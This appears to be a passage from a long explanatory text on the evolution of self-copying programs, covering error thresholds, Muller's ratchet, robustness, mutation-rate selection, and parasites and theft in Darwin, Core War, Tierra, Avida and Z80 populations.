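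σ(1 − u)^L > 1

If the left side is less than 1, the program's share of the population shrinks every generation, however good the program is. Solving for u gives the error threshold, 1 − σ^(−1/L), which is very close to (ln σ)/L. For a program of 1,000 instructions with a twofold advantage, u must stay below about 0.0007, or one error per 1,440 instructions.

A bigger advantage raises the threshold only a little, because the threshold depends on the logarithm of the advantage. With a tenfold advantage, the threshold is only 0.0023. Length matters more, since doubling a program's length halves the error rate it can tolerate. Eigen concluded that copying must become more accurate as sequences carry more information.

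Below the threshold, the program settles at a share of [σ(1 − u)^L − 1]/(σ − 1), with its mutants making up the rest. For L = 1,000 and σ = 2:

| Error rate per instruction | Intact copies | Share of the best program |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 90% | 81% |
| 0.0003 | 74% | 48% |
| 0.0006 | 55% | 10% |
| 0.0007 | 50% | 0% |

The best program therefore becomes rare well before it disappears. The population can survive the loss of its best program, because the error threshold depends on how types compare with each other, while extinction depends on whether any type can still replace itself. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) illustrates this with two types. One leaves three copies and the other two, but the better type loses twice as large a share of its copies to mutation. When it loses half of them and the other type loses a quarter, each leaves 1.5 copies of its own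 kind. At any higher mutation rate the better type disappears, but the inferior one keeps growing until it too loses half its copies.

The simple formula assumes that every error does harm and that no later error repairs it. The second assumption is reasonable for long programs. If one instruction in 1,000 is wrong, the next random error will almost certainly hit one of the 999 correct ones. The first is less safe, because many programs contain instructions that make no difference. L should count only the instructions that matter, so an estimate based on total length can be far too pessimistic. As late as 2005, Bull and colleagues noted that nobody had demonstrated an error threshold experimentally.

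### Muller's ratchet

Even when the rate of copying errors stays below the threshold, a small population can lose its best programs by chance. The geneticist Hermann Muller described this process in 1964, and it became known as Muller's ratchet because, like a ratchet, it moves in only one direction.

Let N be the number of programs in the population and U the average number of new harmful errors in each copy. Let s be the fraction by which each error reduces the number of copies its carrier leaves, so that a program with two errors leaves (1 − s)² times as many as one with none. In a large population, the expected number of programs with no harmful errors is

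N e^(−U/s)

The formula comes from a balance between mutation and selection. When error-free programs are copied, a fraction e^(−U) of the copies are also error-free. The error-free share of the population therefore stays constant only if the average program leaves e^(−U) times as many copies as an error-free one. If the number of errors per program follows a Poisson distribution with mean m, the usual pattern for counts of independent rare events, the average program leaves e^(−sm) times as many copies as an error-free one. These two factors are equal when m = U/s, and in a Poisson distribution with that mean, a fraction e^(−U/s) of programs have no errors.

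With U = 0.5 and s = 0.1, programs carry five errors on average. About 7 programs in a population of 1,000 have none, but in a population of 100 the expected number is less than one. The size of such a small group varies by chance between generations and will eventually reach zero. The best remaining programs then have one error each, and the ratchet has clicked. Chance can eliminate these programs in the same way, so the ratchet can click again.

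Mild errors accumulate more easily than serious ones because selection takes longer to remove them. If each error reduced a program's fitness by 2 percent instead of 10, even a population of a billion would be expected to contain no error-free program, although each additional error would do less damage.

Bull and colleagues relate the ratchet to the error threshold. Selection favours the best type below the threshold, so the type can be lost only by chance. It disappears much faster above the threshold, because selection then works against it.

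Exchanging code can reverse the ratchet. If one program has an error in its first half and another has one in its second half, combining their good halves restores an error-free program. Sexual reproduction recombines organisms' genes in the same way. Software can also be restored from an archived original, as long as someone or something reinstalls it.

### Mutational meltdown

The ratchet can eventually destroy the population, a process called mutational meltdown. Michael Lynch and colleagues worked out the theory in the early 1990s. The meltdown begins slowly because most populations can produce more offspring than there is room for, and the surplus hides the damage.

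Suppose a machine has room for 1,000 programs and an error-free program leaves four viable copies per generation. With U = 0.5 and s = 0.1 as before, the average program leaves about 2.4. Each click of the ratchet reduces this average by a tenth, but the machine stays full at first, so counting the programs would not reveal the decline. After eight clicks the average is about 1.04, and after nine it is 0.94, so the programs no longer replace themselves and the population begins to shrink.

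As the population shrinks, the damage speeds up. In a population of 1,000, the group with the fewest errors has about seven members. At 500 it has about three, and at 100 fewer than one. Chance therefore eliminates this group more often, which advances the ratchet and reduces the number of copies further. Drift also becomes stronger, so it can spread harmful mutations that selection would have removed from a larger population. A small population also produces fewer beneficial mutations that could make up for the loss.

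The number of programs is a poor warning sign of a meltdown, because it falls much later than the number of viable copies each program could leave if there were unlimited room. Hintze observed meltdowns in populations of small language models that copied and mutated their own weights.

### Survival of the flattest

The calculations so far treat the share of harmful errors as fixed, but programs can differ in how many errors they survive. According to *Evolution of mutational robustness* (Wilke and Adami, 2003), geneticists overlooked this for more than 30 years and thought that the average fitness of an asexual population, relative to its fastest member, depended only on the mutation rate. That result, published in 1966, holds only if the fastest member has no instructions that can change harmlessly.

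Wilke and Adami give an example in which every mutation is either harmless or fatal. In strain A one mutation in ten is harmless, and in strain B one in five. If half of all copies contain a mutation, 55 percent of A's copies are viable and 60 percent of B's. If nearly every copy contains a mutation, the figures are about 10 and 20 percent. A strain's growth rate is its copying speed times the share of its copies that are viable. So if A copies 1.5 times as fast as B, it outgrows B at the lower mutation rate but grows more slowly than B at the higher one.

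Biologists often picture fitness as height in a landscape where neighbouring points are programs that differ by one mutation. A fast but fragile program sits on a high, narrow peak, and most mutations take its offspring down a steep slope. A slower, robust program sits on a lower, flatter peak. At high mutation rates the slower program can outcompete the faster one, an effect called "survival of the flattest".

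Wilke, Adami and three colleagues tested this in 2001 with Avida, a system in which self-copying programs compete for processor time. They started with 40 ancestors and let each evolve in two environments for 1,000 generations. According to Caltech's announcement of the study, the environments were identical except that one had a mutation rate four times as high. The researchers then chose the 12 pairs of descendants that differed most in copying speed. In each pair, the program from the low-mutation environment was at least 50 percent faster, and in two pairs it was more than ten times as fast.

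The two programs in each pair competed directly at a range of mutation rates. In all 12 pairs, the faster program won at low rates, but the slower one drove it to extinction at high rates. In one pair, the advantage switched to the slower program at a mutation rate of about 1.25.

When copying is unreliable enough, selection can therefore make a line of programs slower. Wilke and Adami suggest that programs become robust by recoding their information to tolerate errors better, which can involve redundancy and giving up highly optimised functions. They admit that they don't really understand what makes a program robust. They also acknowledge that virologists had not clearly shown slower strains displacing faster ones in this way in RNA viruses, which also mutate rapidly. The Avida result is strong evidence that the effect can occur, but it doesn't show how common it is outside Avida.

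### Selection on the mutation rate

Programs can also avoid harmful copying errors by mutating less often. If the mutation rate is heritable, selection can change it. But too low a rate prevents adaptation, so the best long-term rate is intermediate. In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) investigated whether selection would find this rate.

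The researchers used Avida populations of 3,600 programs, each 100 instructions long. A program's processor speed doubled for every rewarded logic function it evolved. They first tried 15 fixed mutation rates, from 0.00001 to 10 mutations per copy, with 50 runs of about 15,000 generations at each. Final fitness was highest at about 4.6 mutations per copy.

That rate also shows how much the simple error threshold depends on its assumptions. At 4.6 mutations per 100 instructions, fewer than one copy in 100 is exact. If every mutation did serious harm, a program would need a more than hundredfold advantage to persist. So either many of the mutations must have been harmless or nearly so, or new functions must have given very large advantages.

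Clune and colleagues then let the mutation rate evolve. Some populations started at a rate of 10 and others at 0.001, and both groups ended far below the best rate, 4.6. Those that started at 10 passed through it on the way down. Populations held at 4.6 typically reached a final fitness billions of times as high as theirs.

Selection can favor programs that don't mutate, even when mutation would help in the long term, because harmful mutations reduce the number of viable copies immediately, while useful ones may take many generations to appear. When the researchers put programs with the best long-term mutation rate in competition with otherwise identical programs that never mutated, the non-mutators won all 50 contests in fewer than 40 generations, even though their descendants could never adapt again. The mutating programs died out before the long-term benefits of mutation could arrive.

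Clune and colleagues suspected that the problem was caused by fitness valleys, which a program can cross only by becoming worse before it becomes better. To test this, they built simpler landscapes, with genomes of ten symbols and an environment that switched every 300 generations. Selection found nearly the best mutation rate when there was no valley or a narrow one, but pushed the rate orders of magnitude too low when the valleys were wide. The process also reinforces itself, because a lower rate makes it less likely that any descendant will cross the valley.

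An earlier theory by Gerrish and colleagues had predicted the opposite, that selection could keep raising the mutation rate of an asexual population until it melted down. Lineages with high mutation rates also produce more beneficial mutations, and can spread along with them. Clune and colleagues reply that this theory seems to assume a fitness landscape without valleys. If so, whether selection leads towards meltdown or stagnation depends on how easily programs can find improvements. Complex software probably has wide valleys, since many improvements require several changes that don't work separately, but experiments in Avida can't establish this.

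### Functions that selection no longer maintains

A program can copy itself accurately enough to avoid both the error threshold and the ratchet, and still lose functions that don't affect how many copies it leaves. Suppose it has a routine that sorts lists, and nothing in its environment rewards sorting. A program with a broken sorting routine leaves as many copies as one with a working routine, so selection does not remove the error.

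If any error breaks a 50-instruction sorting routine, the chance that it still works after t generations is (1 − u)^(50t), where u is the error rate per instruction. At a rate of 0.0005, the 1,000 essential instructions of a program with a twofold advantage are safe from the error threshold, but half of all lines of descent will have lost the ability to sort within 28 generations. A larger population helps against the ratchet but not against this loss, because the chance of losing the routine is the same in every line.

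Unused code may disappear even faster if keeping it uses resources. A program that drops the sorting routine is shorter and can copy itself sooner, so selection favours the loss.

Hintze observed both processes in small self-copying language models. Each model in one lineage carried 100 facts and learned to answer questions about them. Selection depended on how many viable copies a model left and how much computing they took, not on its answers. After 300 steps, copying errors had changed 26 of the 100 lines that held the facts, and the model answered 84 of the questions correctly. Another lineage carried a short story that nothing ever read. Two deletions helped to shorten it from 2,141 bytes to 1,282, so every later copy took less computing. Each result comes from a single lineage of tiny models, so the experiment shows that the decay happens but not how fast it would be in other systems.

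### If copies are exact

Most of this depends on copying errors, and computers make very few. A digital file can also come with a hash, a short number computed from its contents that will almost certainly change if any part of the file does. A program that copies the file can compare the copy's hash with the original's and copy the file again if they differ. The theory of the error threshold was developed for molecules, which have no equally reliable check.

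The objection is right about accumulated copying errors. Without checking, an eight-gigabyte weight file would be very vulnerable to them. It contains 64 billion bits, and if all of them mattered, Eigen's formula implies that a twofold advantage would preserve the file only if copying made less than one error in about 92 billion bits. With checking, the error rate is effectively zero, and so is U, so the ratchet doesn't turn and no meltdown starts. Chance can still eliminate the best of several existing programs in a small population, but an archived copy can bring it back.

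Exact copying also prevents adaptation. Eigen pointed out that a system with perfect copying can only select among the types it already has, so it cannot evolve further. A language model that spreads by copying its weight file has the same limitation. If the environment changes, for example because a service the model relies on starts requiring a different format, every copy will fail in the same way.

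Selection for accurate copying may even stop a population of programs from evolving. The non-mutators in Avida quickly outcompeted the others, and some of Hintze's populations of language models disabled their own mutation and stopped evolving. Organisms can't copy themselves perfectly, and copying more accurately takes them more time and energy. Software can come much closer to perfect copying while using little of either.

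People improve software by making variants on purpose, rather than waiting for copying errors, and keeping the ones that do best. A language model can do the same. This restores adaptation, but also the decay of functions that nobody selects for. A hash can confirm that a copy matches the new version, but it can't detect a function lost since the old version, because the two versions are supposed to differ.

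Suppose each new version of a program has a 2 percent chance of breaking some function that its developers never test. After 35 versions, the function has about a 50 percent chance of still working, no matter how many perfect copies are made of each version.

Deliberate changes can also be worse than random ones, because selection may favour a change that damages an untested function. In the simulated market that charged for output, for example, accuracy collapsed because selection favoured brevity, and copying errors played no part.

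Developers can reduce the damage by testing more functions, but they can test only those they think of. They can also restrict changes to one part of a program and copy the rest exactly. Hintze tried something similar with a lineage whose code deliberately varied only a small controller for a simple game. The controller became perfect in 107 steps. Selection acted only on the controller and the ability to reproduce, and copying errors still occurred in the rest of the code. One error doubled the resources needed to make a copy in some of the models, and another damaged the code that produced the variation. Copying everything except the controller exactly would have prevented both. Isolating changes this way is harder when the variation is in a language model's weights, because many functions can depend on the same weights and a change made to improve one may harm another.

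## Parasites and arms races among self-copying programs

A rival program can also ruin code, and programmers wrote programs to do this for sport long before anyone managed to evolve them.

### Darwin and Core War

In August 1961 Victor Vyssotsky of Bell Laboratories invented Darwin, a game in which the players' programs copied themselves into free memory and erased one another. A separate program, the umpire, kept track of the memory. A player's program could use the umpire to check what occupied an address, and could then erase the occupant or copy itself into free space. Each species could protect up to 20 addresses, and a program that checked a protected address lost control of the processor to the program there.

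*Darwin, a Game of Survival of the Fittest among Programs* (1971), by Vyssotsky and two colleagues at Bell Laboratories, describes some of the programs that killed others. Douglas McIlroy's took up only 15 addresses because it had no code for reproducing, and it won a few rounds while its opponents still searched badly. Robert Morris's took up 44 and learned from its attacks. When it found the edge of an unknown program, it probed a few addresses further in. If this worked, it used the same distance on its next victim. If it hit a protected address, it tried a different distance next time. Its new copies started with a distance that had worked. No other program could beat it, and the players gave up the game.

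One number in Morris's program could therefore vary and pass to the program's copies. People wrote everything else and revised it between games after studying one another's code.

In 1984 A. K. Dewdney published a successor, Core War, which runs on a simulated computer with 8,000 unprotected memory addresses. The programs take turns running one instruction each, and a program loses when it reaches an instruction that the machine can't run. The shortest program, Imp, is a single instruction that copies itself to the next address, where it runs and copies itself again. If Imp passes through a rival's code, the rival usually ends up running Imp's instruction and becomes a second Imp.

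Programs in such games could copy themselves, but Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, thought them unlikely to evolve, because almost any random change to ordinary machine code breaks it. A second obstacle was that nothing protected the programs from being overwritten. Adami, in *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life*, describes a 1989 experiment in which Steen Rasmussen of Los Alamos National Laboratory filled a simulated memory with self-copying Core War programs. The programs overwrote their neighbours as they copied themselves, and the populations soon died out.

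### How Tierra works

Ray designed Tierra to avoid both problems. He made it a virtual computer, partly so that programs that evolved in it could not escape and spread as viruses.

The machine has 32 instructions, and none of them contains a number. In ordinary machine code, an instruction might tell the processor to jump to address 3,715, and a copying error in that number sends the program somewhere useless. A Tierra program instead marks places in its code with short patterns of two do-nothing instructions, written as 0 and 1. To reach a place marked 1100, the program gives the opposite pattern, 0011, and the machine searches outwards for the nearest 1100, which may lie inside another program.

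Memory holds about 60,000 instructions. Each program can write only to its own block and to one other block it reserves for its offspring, but it can read and run code anywhere. So unlike Rasmussen's programs, they can't overwrite one another, but they can use one another's code.

The machine runs each program in turn for a short time on the processor. The experimenter decides how that time depends on the program's length. Equal times favour short programs, because they take fewer steps to copy, while times proportional to length favour neither short nor long programs.

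When memory is about 80 percent full, a routine called the reaper starts removing programs from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom and rise as others are removed. A program also moves up when one of its instructions fails, so the reaper mostly removes old and faulty programs.

Mutations arise in several ways. The machine flips a random bit in memory about once per 10,000 instructions it runs, and a bit in a new copy about once per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Instructions also occasionally misfire, for example by adding two instead of one.

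Ray started each run with one program of 80 instructions, called the ancestor. The ancestor finds its own beginning and end, reserves a block of memory of that length, copies itself there one instruction at a time, and then starts the offspring running. Its first copy takes 839 steps. At the copying error rates above, between 3 and 8 percent of its copies contain a flipped bit. After about 400,000 steps the memory holds about 375 programs, and the reaper starts removing them.

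### From the ancestor to cheaters

The ancestor's copying routine begins with the marker 1100, and the program ends with the marker 1110. A single flipped bit can turn the first marker into the second. The program then treats the start of its copying routine as its own end, calculates its length as 45 and copies only its first 45 instructions, so the offspring has no copying routine. When the offspring calls one, the machine finds the nearest match in a neighbour's code, usually searching no further than 200 to 400 instructions away. The offspring then uses the neighbour's routine to copy itself.

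This is a mild parasite. Ray notes that it does its host no direct harm, since it uses its own turns on the processor and leaves the host's code intact. It harms the host indirectly, by competing with it. The ancestor's copying loop takes ten steps per instruction, so copying the parasite's 45 instructions takes about 450 steps, while copying the host's 80 takes about 800. With equal turns, the parasite finishes first. Because memory is full, every birth also brings some older program closer to removal. Early in a run, most programs leave only one offspring before the reaper reaches them, so a program that copies itself slowly may leave none.

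But parasites can't take over the population completely, because they can't copy themselves alone. As hosts become scarce, most parasites find no copying routine within reach. Their failed searches count as errors, which move them up the reaper's queue. The parasites die off, the hosts recover, and the cycle begins again.

Parasites can also keep a population diverse. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray put together hosts of 20 different lengths, with mutation switched off. After 30 million steps only the eight shortest kinds remained, much as the principle of competitive exclusion predicts. When Ray added the 45-instruction parasite and repeated the trial, 16 kinds remained, including the parasite.

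In evolving populations, some hosts with 79 instructions became resistant to parasites. When Ray placed a parasite between two of these hosts, its descendants soon died out, whereas among copies of the ancestor they persisted indefinitely. Resistant hosts sometimes dominated for long periods, while new parasites kept appearing and failing. Occasionally a parasite with 51 instructions overcame this resistance. It differed from the 45-instruction parasite in one place, where seven instructions of unknown origin had replaced one. None of 14 other 51-instruction parasites could invade.

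Some hosts evolved another defence against parasites that borrow their copying routine. An ordinary host's routine returns control to the parasite when it finishes, but in these hosts it jumps to the host's own reproduction code, which loads the host's location and length into the parasite's processor. From then on, the parasite uses its turns to copy the host. Ray calls such hosts hyperparasites. The first parasites had only competed with their hosts, but hyperparasites took the parasites' processor time and drove them to extinction.

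With the parasites gone, most of the programs in memory were close relatives. Then 61-instruction programs that could reproduce only next to their own kind took over. To start a new copy, such a program jumps to a marker at the end of its code. If a similar program sits just before it in memory, the jump lands on the same marker at the end of that neighbour's code, and execution continues into the program's own beginning. Ray suggests that high relatedness provided the conditions for this cooperation. It is a weak test of Hamilton's rule, though, because the neighbour seems to give up nothing by having the marker there. Ray identifies shorter code as the advantage, since cooperators were 24 percent shorter than the ancestor.

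Cheaters 27 instructions long eventually invaded, settling between cooperators and capturing control of the processor as it passed from one to the next. The whole sequence took about a billion steps, or roughly 17 hours on the larger computers Ray used. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million steps. Ray describes the later stages through examples, without saying how often they occurred, so it is unclear how many runs would produce cheaters.

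### What Tierra's rules made possible

The parasites in Tierra are good evidence that exploitation can arise without anyone designing it. The ancestor program could only copy itself, and no rule rewarded taking anything from a neighbour. Ray told the University of Delaware's *Messenger* that he "had no idea that Tierra would get all these different types".

The rules determined which kinds of program could arise. The 45-instruction program became a parasite only because its search could reach a neighbour's code and the machine let it run that code. If programs could run only their own instructions, it would have been a failed copy. Because of the ban on overwriting, evolution in Tierra couldn't produce killers like those in Darwin, so their absence isn't evidence of restraint.

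The machine also imposed mutations on every program, so no lineage could stop evolving by copying itself exactly, as the non-mutating programs did in Avida. At the highest rates, where mutations hit at least half the programs in each generation, the populations often died out. Ray found that once parasites had evolved, evolution could continue without imposed mutations, because parasites make inexact copies and move pieces of code between programs.

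Whether short code had an advantage depended on how turns were allocated. When the allocation favoured short programs, evolution produced a 22-instruction program that copied itself in 146 steps, nearly six times as fast as the ancestor. When it favoured long programs, they grew, reaching more than 23,000 instructions in one run. When it favoured neither, programs stayed near 80 instructions for at least 178 million steps, then abruptly gave way to programs of 400 to 800 instructions.

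A program of 22 instructions can reproduce because the machine provides much of what reproduction requires. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) points out that worlds like Tierra supply memory allocation, scheduling and a command for dividing. Programs could also exploit these services. Late in one long run, Ray found a program with an adaptation that doubled its share of processor time.

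### Parasites in Avida

Avida, the system used in the survival-of-the-flattest experiment, dates from 1993 and changed several of these rules. Adami and Brown, in *Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"*, placed programs on a grid, where each newborn replaces the oldest program in its immediate neighbourhood. Tierra's single queue lets a successful program displace others anywhere in memory, which tends to make the population uniform. In Avida a new type spreads from neighbour to neighbour, so more variety survives.

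Each program in Avida also has its own private memory (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026, *Digital Red Queen*), so it can't borrow a neighbour's copying routine. A program's basic allowance of processor time is proportional to its length, which removes the automatic advantage of short code. Programs can earn extra time by reading numbers, applying a logic function and writing out the answer. Adami explains that the designers deliberately left almost no room for programs to evolve in response to one another, because they wanted to understand evolution in a simple environment first.

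Researchers added parasites to Avida in 2011, according to *Co-evolution of replicators and their parasites* (2023). The parasites are a separate class of program, and *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities* notes that free-living programs can't evolve into them. Avida therefore can't show parasitism arising unprompted, as Tierra does, but researchers can add and remove parasites at will and measure the effect on hosts.

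*Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) compared 50 populations with parasites to 50 without. Hosts got the resource they needed to reproduce by performing any of nine logic functions. The simplest take one basic logic operation and the hardest, called EQU, takes at least five, but harder functions earned no more of the resource. A parasite could infect a host if the two shared at least one function, and it then took 80 percent of the host's processor time. All populations started with a host that could perform only NOT, one of the two simplest functions, and ran long enough for nearly 8,000 generations at that host's original speed.

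EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of the others. In an earlier Avida experiment without parasites, it evolved in 23 of 50 populations, but the experimenters had rewarded all the simpler functions, giving larger rewards for harder ones. Parasites had nearly as large an effect without any such reward.

Zaman and colleagues argue that an arms race in which each harder function defeats the parasites that cope with easier ones is not a sufficient explanation for this. A hard function gives no protection in itself, because a parasite that can perform EQU infects an EQU host as easily as a NOT parasite infects a NOT host. Hosts could have kept cycling through the same functions, abandoning one when parasites caught up and returning to it later.

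Parasites prevented this by keeping their old abilities. Many could perform four or five functions, while most hosts performed only one, since each additional function would have given parasites another way to infect the host. A host that went back to an old function would usually meet parasites that could still perform it. To escape, hosts had to evolve functions that few parasites could perform, and these were increasingly the difficult ones.

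Zaman and colleagues tested this explanation by changing what the hosts faced:

| What the hosts faced | Complexity of host functions |
|---|---|
| Parasites that evolved along with them | Highest |
| Evolving parasites for the first half, then none | Intermediate |
| A fixed mix of parasites from halfway through an earlier run | Intermediate |
| A replay of the changing parasites from an earlier run | Intermediate |
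| One selected parasite mutant at a time | No higher than without parasites |
| No parasites | Lowest |

The single-mutant test is the most informative. It kept the alternation of attack and defence but discarded the population of older parasites in each round. The gain in complexity disappeared. Frozen and replayed parasites had some effect, but less than parasites that could respond to the current hosts.

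Hosts that had evolved with parasites could also adapt more readily. Mutations that swapped one function for another were more than ten times as common in these hosts as in those that had evolved without parasites. Such a mutation could let a host's offspring escape infection in a single step.

Parasites can therefore counteract the loss of functions that selection no longer maintains. In another set of runs that started with EQU hosts, complexity fell with or without parasites, but it levelled off at a higher value with them. "Complexity" has a narrow meaning here, since a typical host became better at only one difficult function. The result also depends on the rule that a parasite enters a host by performing the same function as that host. If parasites entered in a way unrelated to the functions hosts perform, hosts might escape them without becoming better at computing.

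### Language models in Core War

Kumar and colleagues, at MIT and the company Sakana AI, used a language model to evolve Core War programs. Their method, Digital Red Queen, is named after the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, that species must constantly adapt just to keep up with their rivals. The method starts with one program. The model, GPT-4.1 mini, then writes and modifies programs while a search algorithm keeps the best, until there is a new champion. Each later round is a search for a program that does well when it shares memory with all the previous champions.

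The search sorts programs by how much memory they reach and how many parallel processes they start, and keeps the best of each kind rather than only the highest scorer overall. This preserves unusual programs that may later lead to something better. Performance dropped when the researchers removed the sorting.

Unlike Tierra, this experiment rewarded destruction directly. At each moment, the living programs split a fixed number of points. If two programs both survive a battle, each scores 1. If one dies halfway through, it scores 0.5 and the survivor scores 1.5. The results therefore can't show whether programs would start attacking without being rewarded for it.

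Programs that the model wrote without any evolution beat an average of 1.7 percent of human-written opponents. Kumar and colleagues then used a single round of their method to evolve a separate specialist against each of 294 human programs. Of these human programs, 96.3 percent lost to or tied with at least one specialist, but the average specialist beat or tied with only 27.9 percent of them. Most specialists could beat the opponent they had evolved against but few others.

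In 96 arms races, each starting from a different human-written program, champions from later rounds did better against human-written programs they had not met during evolution. One champion beat about 80 percent of these unfamiliar programs. The strongest programs tended to start many parallel processes, since an attacker has to stop all of them to win.

The champions from different runs also grew more alike in how they performed against the same opponents, while their code remained just as varied. Similar pressures seem to have produced similar behaviour from different code, much as birds and bats evolved wings separately. The tendency was weak, though, and appeared only when the researchers combined many runs.

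Old opponents mattered here, as they did in Avida. When each new program had to beat only the latest champion, the runs produced many rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The inventors of Darwin had seen populations rise and fall in the same kind of rotation. Making each program face up to ten rounds of earlier champions reduced the number of cycles by 77 percent. An arms race is therefore more likely to produce general ability if programs keep facing old opponents.

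In Core War, the experimenters kept older champions as opponents, but those champions never changed in response to new ones. The experimenters also chose which programs to develop further, so a program's own copying was only a battle tactic and did not determine whether it had descendants in the next round. Kumar and colleagues suggest letting many programs evolve together in a shared environment. This would make the method more like Tierra, but with a language model supplying the mutations.

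## Energy theft and cooperation among self-copying programs

Tierra and Avida started with a handwritten self-copying program. More recent experiments start with random bytes. In one of them, programs use energy for every instruction they run and can steal energy from one another.

### Self-copiers from random bytes

Researchers at Google developed the method in *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024). They started with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. Only 10 of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, which could move a pointer, change a byte, copy a byte or control a loop. In each round the computer paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result as one program and cut it in half. At first this mostly scrambled bytes. But if one half happened to contain a loop that copied that half over the other, the cut left two copies,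 and each could do the same to its next partner.

Although no rule rewarded copying, self-copying programs took over in 40 percent of runs within 16,000 rounds, and did so about as often without mutation. Only 3 of 1,000 runs had a takeover within 128 rounds, so self-copiers were rarely present from the start. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copiers arose mainly because programs rewrote themselves and each other.

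Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), from the same team, revised that conclusion in *BFF* after finding a way to test whether a single program could copy itself. Running programs in pairs produced the first self-copier after about 5 million tests. Writing programs at random, with instructions making up half the bytes, took only about 450,000 tests. Pairing is therefore not an especially good way to find a self-copier, though a self-copier can't spread without it.

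The method also works with instructions for the Z80, a real 8-bit microprocessor. No self-copiers arose in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, even after billions of runs. The shortest one the researchers could write in it took up 60 bytes, and a program that long may be too unlikely to form by chance.

### Paying for every instruction

Jha and colleagues ran their energy theft experiment on a population of 16,384 Z80 programs, each with 32 random bytes. Each program started with 255 units of energy, the most it could hold, and received 24 more each round. Every instruction used one unit.

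Energy also determines how fast a program runs. The two programs in a pair run at the same time, and each one's chance of running the next instruction equals its share of the pair's energy. If one has 150 units and the other 50, the first runs about three instructions for every one the second runs.

A program reproduces by writing its code over its partner's. It can also run an instruction called STEAL, which takes energy from the partner but loses a fifth of it in the transfer. In most runs the experimenters fixed the amount taken, but in some the programs could set it themselves.

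Jha and colleagues call programs that copy themselves without stealing energy "cooperators", though they acknowledge that these programs still overwrite their partners. "Non-thieves" is a better name, because the experiment can show whether programs stop stealing energy, but all of them reproduce by destroying another program.

### The payoff from stealing

Suppose copying takes 11 instructions, as it does for an efficient self-copier written by hand, and a thief steals 16 units once per encounter. The thief gains 12.8 units and its partner loses 16. The table gives the change in energy for the program named at the left:

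| | Partner doesn't steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't steal | 24 − 11 = 13 | 13 − 16 = −3 |
| Steals | 13 + 12.8 = 25.8 | 13 + 12.8 − 16 = 9.8 |

Stealing gains a program 12.8 units whatever its partner does, but two programs that steal from each other end up with 9.8 units each instead of 13, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. By Hamilton's rule, selection would favour restraint only if relatedness exceeded 0.8, which is the 12.8 units a program gives up by not stealing divided by the 16 its partner would have lost. Random pairing gives a relatedness of zero, so on these payoffs alone, thieves should take over.

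### How common theft became

With random pairing and continuing mutation, theft stayed rare at every amount Jha and colleagues tried in these runs, which lasted 6 million rounds.

Mutation might have kept theft rare by breaking the STEAL instruction, so the test was repeated without mutation. The starting population was random, except that working self-copiers were placed in 1 percent of it and, separately, the STEAL instruction in 1 percent. Thieves remained below 20 percent of the population. Theft also fell sharply when the energy taken per theft rose from 16 units to 32.

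In another set of runs, the researchers shortened STEAL to a single byte, which made it easier to evolve and harder to break. They varied both the amount taken and the share that reached the thief, with ten runs for each combination. Thieves were more common here:

| Units taken per theft | Average share of thieves |
|---|---|
| 4 | 11% |
| 8 | 17% |
| 16 | 31% |
| 24 | 8% |
| 32 | 23% |
| 64 | 30% |

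The shares don't follow a simple trend. Selection seems to have kept thieves in the minority without eliminating them.

### Do thieves starve?

Jha and colleagues' main explanation is that thieves waste the energy they need for copying. They consider a thief that steals at every step of copying, whereas the payoff table covers a single theft. At 16 units per theft, each step uses 4.2 of the pair's units, one for the instruction and 3.2 lost in the transfer. Eleven steps use 46.2 units. If neither program has saved any energy, the pair has 48 units, which is just enough for the thief to finish. At 32 units per theft, each step uses 7.4 units, and the energy runs out during the seventh step. Copying then stops partway, leaving a garbled mixture of the two programs.

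In general, if ε is each program's income, L the number of copying steps, δ the amount taken and α the share that reaches the thief, the thief starves when

2ε < L(1 + (1 − α)δ)

By this formula, scarcity discourages theft. With L at 11 and α at 0.8, a thief with an income of 24 starves if it takes more than about 17 units at a time. The limit falls to about 6 at an income of 12 and rises to about 53 at an income of 64. In the Hawk-Dove calculations, scarcity could favour fighting because a program that retreated had little to gain later. Here, scarcity can make theft self-defeating because a thief needs energy to finish its copy.

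However, the formula ignores savings, although a program can store up to 255 units, and it lets the partner's energy fall below zero, which the experiment doesn't allow. A partner with 24 units has nothing left after two thefts of 16. If a thief can take only what its partner has, it wastes at most a fifth of 24 units, or 4.8, and has plenty left for copying.

Starvation is more plausible when two thieves meet, because they can steal the same energy back and forth, losing a fifth of it each time. At 16 units per theft, 48 units are enough for about 11 steps between the two, so neither is likely to complete 11 steps itself. This would limit thieves most when they are common, which is consistent with thieves persisting as a minority.

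The runs that varied the efficiency of theft are harder to explain by starvation. According to the formula, a thief that receives 25 percent of the energy it steals should starve at every amount tested except the smallest, while one that receives 95 percent should not starve at any of them. Yet thieves averaged 21 percent of the population in the first case and 20 percent in the second. Jha and colleagues agree that energy loss alone can't explain why theft stayed limited.

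### Who copies whom, and when

To look for another cause, they built a simpler model with 1,000 agents that each always cooperate or always defect. Two cooperators gain 2 units of energy each, and two defectors lose 0.5 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gains 3.5 and the cooperator loses 2. In every encounter, one agent's strategy replaces the other's, and the chance that an agent's strategy is the one kept equals that agent's share of the pair's energy.

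Defectors took over when the model measured that energy after the payoffs, but cooperators took over when it was measured before them, even though the payoffs were the same and partners still met at random.

The reason seems to be that energy stays in place when a strategy spreads, so the winning strategy ends up in both places and gets both agents' energy. If the payoffs come too late to affect who wins, a defector only moves energy between two places that will soon hold the same strategy, and some is lost in the transfer. Two cooperators add 4 units to the pair's total, a mixed pair adds 1.5, and two defectors lose 1. If copying happens before the payoffs, the partners are already identical when they play, so copying creates the assortment that random pairing lacks.

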